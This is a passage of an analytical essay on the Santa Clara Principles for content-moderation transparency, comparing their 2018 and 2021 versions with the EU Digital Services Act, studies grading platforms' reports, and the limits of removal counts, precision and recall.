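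If the police had flagged the video, the 2018 Principles would have required the platform to tell Leila only that a government was involved. Under the 2021 text, the platform must name the agency unless the law forbids it. It must also publish how many requests each country made and how many requests it refused. For each request, it must report which body made it, whether a court was involved, and whether the request relied on the law or on the platform's own rules. This reporting would cover requests from the British referral unit that Bankston and Woolery had worried about.

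Governments, like platforms, have duties under the principles. They should publish their own requests, including those from local bodies, and let companies publish them too. Any ban on publication needs a clear legal basis and must be necessary and proportionate. At the launch, a speaker from ARTICLE 19's office for Mexico and Central America said that Mexico had sent Facebook, Google and Twitter around 30,000 takedown requests in recent years (transcript in IGF's *The New Santa Clara Principles*, 2021). The coalition cannot make governments comply, so the duties on platforms are more likely to make such requests public.

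The 2021 principles cover software in much more detail than the 2018 version. Platforms should use it to find or remove content only when they have "sufficiently high confidence" in its accuracy. They should publish when they use it, the main criteria it applies, how much people oversee it, and how its accuracy varies by language and type of content. But the principles set no threshold for accuracy and do not define it. Suppose a platform scans a million videos, of which 1,000 are terrorist propaganda. Its software catches 900 of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, or 9,990 videos. The software has classified 99 percent of all the videos correctly, but 92 percent of the videos it flagged are not propaganda. The platform could satisfy the wording of the principles by publishing only the first figure, although the second matters far more to people whose videos are wrongly flagged.

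The coalition also extended the principles to paid content. Rogoff and Maréchal explain in *Santa Clara Principles 2.0* that Ranking Digital Rights had argued for at least as much openness about targeted advertising as about users' posts. Under the revised text, an advertiser whose ad a platform removes has the same claim to notice and appeal as Leila. The Santa Clara Principles consultation report says that the revision also brings more openness about how software targets ads, but the final text has no specific requirement on targeting or on who paid for an ad.

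### Why the authors opposed turning the text into law

The 2021 Principles state that they are not a template for regulation, and the Santa Clara Principles' *A Note to Regulators* gives four reasons. Services differ so much that one legal standard would be too expensive for some and discourage new competitors. Governments could use the text as a pretext for restricting speech. Each country has its own laws and culture. Online services change so quickly that rules copied from the text could soon be obsolete.

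Lawmakers had already borrowed from the first version. Goldman's *Comments on the “Platform Accountability and Consumer Transparency Act” (the “PACT Act”)* (2020) describes a set of "Santa Clara Principles provisions" in the US bill. Texas passed H.B. 20, which has a similar reporting duty, in 2021. *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 120.053* (2021) requires large platforms to sort their figures by the rule broken and the source of the alert, and to publish them with an open license in a machine-readable format.

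The Texas law supports the warning about governments. It combined these reports with a ban on moderating posts for the viewpoint they express, which EFF considered an unconstitutional attack on the platforms' right to choose what they publish. The law also shows how quickly a borrowed rule can become outdated. It took effect on December 2, 2021, and six days later the coalition released a text in which reporting the source of flags was mostly optional.

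The argument about scale is weaker, because a law can exempt small services. The 2020 bill exempted services from its reporting duty if they had fewer than a million monthly users and less than $25 million in revenue. The Texas law applies only to platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States. Goldman, in *Texas Enacts Social Media Censorship Law to Benefit Anti-Vaxxers & Spammers*, objects that it gives a platform no time to prepare after crossing that threshold. A transition period would solve that problem. National differences are a reason for each country to adapt the text, but they do not rule out legislation.

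The organizations behind the Principles take a less absolute position than the note suggests. EFF wrote that the reporting duties in the Texas law "might be appropriate" in a carefully written law. The 2021 text asks governments to consider how to encourage openness, including through regulation. In *Talk Notes on the Constitutionality of Transparency Requirements for Internet Services*, Goldman goes further than the note and questions whether the US Constitution allows the government to compel such reports at all. This objection would apply even to a well-written law, but only in the United States. The note's four reasons justify caution about copying the text, but they do not show that disclosure should remain voluntary.

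### The burden on small services

The full list may be too much for a small service, even as a voluntary standard. Recording the rule, source and country of each removal is mostly a one-time effort, because software can then add up the figures. Appeals take more work, since a person has to review each one, and a service with one moderator has nobody else to review that moderator's decisions. If users and advocates expect the full list from everyone, they may favor the largest platforms, which can most easily meet it.

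In the consultation, InternetLab, a Brazilian research center, proposed giving smaller companies longer deadlines for their reports. PEN America, a writers' organization, suggested a simple scale on which growing companies could rate their own progress. The Centre for Internet and Society in India wanted a separate consultation with small companies, because too little was known about the costs.

The coalition considered adding requirements for services as they passed certain thresholds, but could not agree on how to measure size, since a service may have many users but little money, or few users but a lot of moderation. Instead, the coalition stopped calling the principles minimum standards. David Greene of EFF said at the launch that the 2018 minimum had in practice suited very few companies, so the new text offers benchmarks that some services will exceed and others cannot yet meet.

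The Santa Clara Principles' *Toolkit for Social Media Companies* tells smaller services to plan for the standards as they grow. It says each platform should publish a road map with goals and target dates for every principle, report progress twice a year, and appoint someone to answer questions from civil society. A platform that can't yet meet a principle should explain why and estimate when it will.

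This lets a small service postpone the expensive parts, but a very small company may struggle even to produce the road maps and progress reports. Without a size threshold, a large platform can also claim that it isn't ready, though its explanation would be public, so critics could compare it with the company's revenue and staff.

The foundational principles apply to small services from the start, and some are demanding. For example, notices and appeals should be available in whatever language a person uses on the service. GitHub had suggested that a small platform could just disclose that its moderators work only in English, but the final text does not include that option.

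## How platforms responded and what the measurements show

### The order of events in 2018

In April 2018, the month before the Santa Clara Principles came out, YouTube published its first removal figures and Facebook published its moderation guidelines. Facebook also began letting users appeal the removal of individual posts that month, at first only for nudity and sexual activity, hate speech and graphic violence. It published its first report on its own removals in May, too soon to have built it in response to the Principles.

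The published text therefore can't have caused these first steps, although the advocacy that led to it may have helped. *Transparency Reports* (2021), from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), notes that voluntary reporting on companies' own removals became more common after the Principles came out. That is true of the industry as a whole, but CDT co-wrote the Principles, and the timing alone doesn't show that they caused the increase.

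On November 13, 2018, OTI and 79 other organizations asked Facebook to let users appeal every removal and to have a person review each appeal. Their letter, the Santa Clara Principles' *An Open Letter to Mark Zuckerberg*, noted that Facebook had wrongly applied its rules to the Philadelphia Museum of Art, a Danish member of parliament and a Philippine news anchor. Press attention helped these three reach Facebook's staff, which ordinary users could not do. The signatories also asked for two figures missing from the 2018 Principles: the number of decisions Facebook had found to be wrong, and the error rate in any audits of removals that nobody had appealed. Nate Cardozo of EFF complained that no data showed how big the problem was.

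In its reply, Facebook listed the kinds of content for which it now allowed appeals, including bullying, terrorist propaganda and spam. A different reviewer usually decided the appeal within 24 hours, though software sometimes handled clear cases. Facebook refused to tell users how it had found their posts, saying this could undermine the confidentiality of people who report content. The concern is reasonable, since a user who knows that software did not find a post can guess that a person reported it. But the user would not learn who, and in six of eight policy areas Facebook had found over 95 percent of the violating content itself. Facebook also declined to break down removals by format, which it did not consider critical. It audited its reviewers' decisions but gave no error rate.

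Twitter then published its first enforcement figures on December 12. Of the three companies' first reports, this is the only one the Principles could plausibly have influenced. Twitter counted both the accounts users reported and the accounts it acted against, as the Open Technology Institute had asked.

### OTI's grades in 2019

*Assessing YouTube, Facebook and Twitter's Content Takedown Policies* (Singh, 2019) graded the three platforms for OTI a year after the Principles came out. Singh divided the Principles into 31 recommendations and judged whether each platform met each one fully, partially or not at all. Singh relied on the platforms' reports, blog posts and press releases, and on their answers to OTI's questions.

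| Platform | Numbers (20 items) | Notice (7 items) | Appeals (4 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 4 full, 3 partial | 5 full | 4 full |
| Facebook | 0 full, 2 partial | 4 full, 1 partial | 3 full |
| Twitter | 2 full, 2 partial | 4 full | 3 full, 1 partial |

The three platforms together fully met 10 percent of the items on numbers, 62 percent of those on notice and 83 percent of those on appeals.

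Part of this gap arises because many of the 20 numbers on the list are breakdowns of the same few totals, so a platform can lose several marks for one missing total, such as the number of tweets Twitter removed. The marks for notice and appeals are easier to earn, because a general policy can be enough. Singh did not test whether notices reached users or whether appeals corrected mistakes.

The platforms had reasons for some of the gaps. Facebook deliberately limited appeal reviewers to what a moderator would normally see, so users could not add information to an appeal. Twitter usually gave appeals to a different team, but could not guarantee this when a case needed rare language skills or specialist knowledge. The main information missing from notices to users was how the platform had detected the content. This omission matters because software had flagged most of the videos in YouTube's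 removal figures, 6,190,148 in all.

Facebook's low score on numbers also reflects a disagreement over what to measure. Facebook published prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. If eight of every 10,000 views are of forbidden nudity, its prevalence is 0.08 percent. Singh welcomed the measure but wanted it to supplement the basic counts, not replace them. Unlike removal counts, prevalence shows how much harmful material people still see. But it doesn't measure how many harmless posts a platform removed, and a platform could lower it by deleting everything doubtful. OTI was right to want both, although the list left out prevalence, so Facebook got no credit for publishing it.

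OTI graded companies, including some of its funders, against a standard it had helped write. Readers can check most of the grades against the published reports, but they can't check the answers that companies gave OTI directly. The scores measure only how closely each platform matched OTI's list. They don't show whether the list had the right items or how well the public could judge a platform's moderation.

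### Endorsement and practice

EFF, another co-author of the Principles, reviewed 16 platforms in June 2019. Its report, *Who Has Your Back?* by Crocker, Gebhart and colleagues, counted only what companies had publicly promised or published. Twelve platforms endorsed the Principles, and 11 let users appeal all removals and suspensions. Only four promised meaningful notice, and only Reddit published the number of appeals it received.

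A platform could earn the mark for endorsement without following the Principles. Apple, Facebook, Google, Twitter, GitHub and Snap said they supported the "spirit" of the Principles, which commits a company to very little. The twelve endorsements came from ten statements, because Facebook's also covered Instagram and Google's covered both YouTube and its app store. Instagram earned no other mark. Pinterest and WordPress.com had not endorsed the Principles, but each earned three marks for its practices.

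Two endorsements are better evidence of influence. Reddit wrote that its new figures on removals helped bring it into line with the Principles, and GitHub wrote that it was working to align its practices with them. Both companies had small moderation teams compared with the largest platforms.

EFF's results also show that a platform's rating depends heavily on the criteria used. Facebook met three of OTI's four items on appeals, but EFF failed it because Facebook excluded cases of "extreme safety concerns" without fully defining them. YouTube had OTI's best score on notice but failed EFF's test because it did not promise to tell users about removals for legal reasons.

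*How transparent are transparency reports?* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2023) compared 13 reports from ten large technology companies with the numbers requested in the 2021 Principles, and no report included all of them. Only Snapchat fully met the request for the total number of posts and accounts acted against, and no company fully met the request for numbers on appeals. Companies did best on government demands. Every report except that of the streaming service Twitch gave the number of demands by country, but only Google consistently named the agency behind each one. Reporting on flags was weakest, and no company published how many flags came from bots.

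Urman and Makhortykh first used the reports available in November 2021, a month before the new Principles came out, and then added reports published up to August 2022. Their study therefore measures how far companies were from the new standard more than how they responded to it. The poor result on flags is also less serious than it looks, because the 2021 text only encourages companies to publish those figures. But the study left out companies with no transparency report, such as Telegram and Quora, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse than the companies studied.

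### What the Digital Services Act made compulsory

The DSA turned several of the voluntary demands into legal duties in the EU. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there. The main differences from the 2021 Principles are:

| Subject | 2021 Principles | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Voluntary and worldwide | Compulsory in the EU, with exemptions for small companies |
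| Notice | The rule broken, how the platform found the content, and how to appeal | A "statement of reasons" with the legal or contractual ground and any use of software |
| Record of single decisions | None | Platforms send each statement, without personal data, to a public EU database |
| Appeals | Number and outcome | Number, outcome and median time to decide |
| Flags | Optional figures | Notices of illegal content, including those from officially approved "trusted flaggers" |
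| Accuracy of software | By language and type of content | Accuracy and error rates, which the largest platforms must give for each official EU language |
| Governments | Requests from any country, and duties for governments themselves | Orders from authorities in EU member states |

The database is the largest addition, because outsiders can use it to check a company's totals. The DSA also requires platforms to separate removals of illegal content from removals under their own rules, but the number of removals on legal grounds can't show how much illegal content users reported. Jella Ohnesorge explains why in *Counting without accountability?* (2025), published by the Berlin internet research institute HIIG. Platforms first check a notice of illegal content against their own rules. If the post breaks those rules, they remove it everywhere and never decide whether it was illegal.

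Ohnesorge studied the 2024 reports of seven large platforms and found that their figures often could not be combined. Facebook, for example, published one table of government orders by country and another by type of content, so readers could not tell how many of Italy's orders concerned terrorism. Since July 2025 the platforms have had to use a common EU template. It fixes the categories, but platforms report only how many items they moderated after a notice, without distinguishing deletion from milder measures.

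### Checking the reports against the EU database

*From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) compared Instagram's first four DSA reports with each other and with the database. In the first report, 94 percent of the 76.3 million content removals fell outside the categories Instagram listed. In the third, Instagram reported 18.0 million account terminations, while the database held 12.6 million. In the fourth, Instagram reported 18.5 million and the database held 23.7 million. Instagram used different terms in the two places, so some of the difference may come from definitions.

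Sekwenz and colleagues also point to unexplained swings, including a 44 percent fall in content removals between the third and fourth reports. Different reporting periods may explain this fall, since the third report covers six months and the fourth only three, according to the dates Ohnesorge lists. On that basis, removals per month rose by about 11 percent.

The first reports to use the common template cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked those of eight platforms against 630 million statements in the database. They compared, among other things, how often each platform had acted on its own initiative under its own rules. The two sources should give roughly the same number:

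| Platform | Actions in the EU database (millions) | Actions in the platform's report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 | 48.25 |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| X | None | 20.87 |

The number of actions in the platforms' reports is close to the number in the database for Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and YouTube's advertising business. For users' content on YouTube, the report lists about 176 times as many actions as the database. The reports and the database also differ on automation. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) had already described how Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but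 marked no decision in the database as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues found the same in the new data.

These comparisons can't show which source is right. A platform may count decisions differently in each source, or use separate teams and systems to produce them. Two sources that agree may still be inaccurate, because a platform could leave the same decisions out of both. Still, the common template has made mismatches much easier to find, and a gap as large as YouTube's is a good reason for a regulator to ask for an explanation.

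### Why a count of removals can't show whether they were correct

Even a perfectly consistent count would leave out the quality of the decisions. Suppose two platforms each have 100,000 posts, of which 2,000 break the rules, and each removes 1,000:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct removals | 900 | 500 |
| Wrong removals | 100 | 500 |
| Rule-breaking posts left online | 1,100 | 1,500 |
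| Precision (share of removals that were correct) | 90% | 50% |
| Recall (share of rule-breaking posts removed) | 45% | 25% |
| Accuracy (share of all posts judged correctly) | 98.8% | 98.0% |

The number of removals is the same, but B mistakenly silences five times as many people. Accuracy is again not very informative, because most posts are harmless.

Appeal figures help compare platforms' mistakes only if users appeal at similar rates. If platform A wrongly removes 100 posts and platform B wrongly removes 500, but users successfully appeal 10 percent of A's mistakes and only 2 percent of B's, both platforms restore ten posts. A better method is to have independent reviewers judge a random sample of removed posts. With 400 posts from platform A, they could usually estimate the share it was right to remove to within about three percentage points. They would need a second sample, from posts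 still online, to estimate how much the platform had missed.

The results also need to be broken down, for example by language. Suppose 900 of A's removals were in English, with 95 percent correct, and 100 were in Arabic, with 45 percent correct. The overall precision would still be 90 percent, even though 55 of the 100 Arabic removals were mistakes. Reviewers who apply the platform's own rules also can't show whether those rules are fair.

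Publishing only the number of posts removed may do harm. CDT warns that a company under pressure to report removing many terrorist posts may delete borderline material, such as news reports about terrorism.

### What YouTube, X and Meta publish in 2026

YouTube's EU report for the second half of 2025 has separate files for users' content and advertisements. For users' content, YouTube reports that its software has accuracy of 98.9 percent and precision of 86 percent, but recall of only 0.15 percent. Taken literally, these figures mean that the software misses nearly everything that breaks the rules, despite its high accuracy. For advertisements, YouTube reports recall of 99.96 percent, so it may have calculated the two recall figures differently. The report also breaks the results down by country, although the EU asks for them by language.

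X's EU report is much better than its entries in the database. Trujillo and colleagues found the report detailed and largely consistent, although it gives the accuracy of X's software in only seven of the 24 official EU languages. In the database, X recorded about 220,000 decisions, all on illegal content and nearly all marked as made without software. It submitted half of them more than a month after making the decision. X publishes only totals for the 20.87 million actions it took under its own rules, so outsiders can't examine them one by one.

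Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes more about its mistakes. For each type of content, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* covers prevalence, the amount of content acted against, the share Meta found before users reported it, appeals and restored posts. Meta says its EU reports also include requests from member states to act on content that breaks Meta's own rules, broken down by country and alleged violation. OTI asked in 2018 for figures on such government requests. Meta now issues its worldwide reports every six months instead of every quarter, to match the EU's schedule.

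In December 2025, seven years after the open letter asked for error rates, Meta began to publish its precision, the share of its removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram. The enforcement report for the first half of 2026 put it at about 91 and 92 percent. Roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also points out that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all content. This figure is far smaller because it is a share of everything users posted, but 0.1 percent of 100 billion posts would still be 100 million.

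Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains how the company estimates its total number of wrong removals. Meta measures precision, the share of removals that were correct, separately for different kinds of content. It uses each result to estimate the number of wrong removals of that kind, then adds up the estimates. Measuring each kind separately keeps the huge volume of spam from hiding mistakes elsewhere. But where a category has too few samples, Meta uses the precision of a broader one, so errors that affect a small group may not show.

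Changes in method can also look like changes in the content. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise in late 2025, from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent, because Meta had changed how it trained the reviewers who label the samples. Meta also announced that it would use AI to help measure prevalence in its next reports. In the next one, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent. Meta credits better enforcement with large language models, but to rule out the change in measurement as a cause, outsiders would need to see the same sample labeled by both methods.
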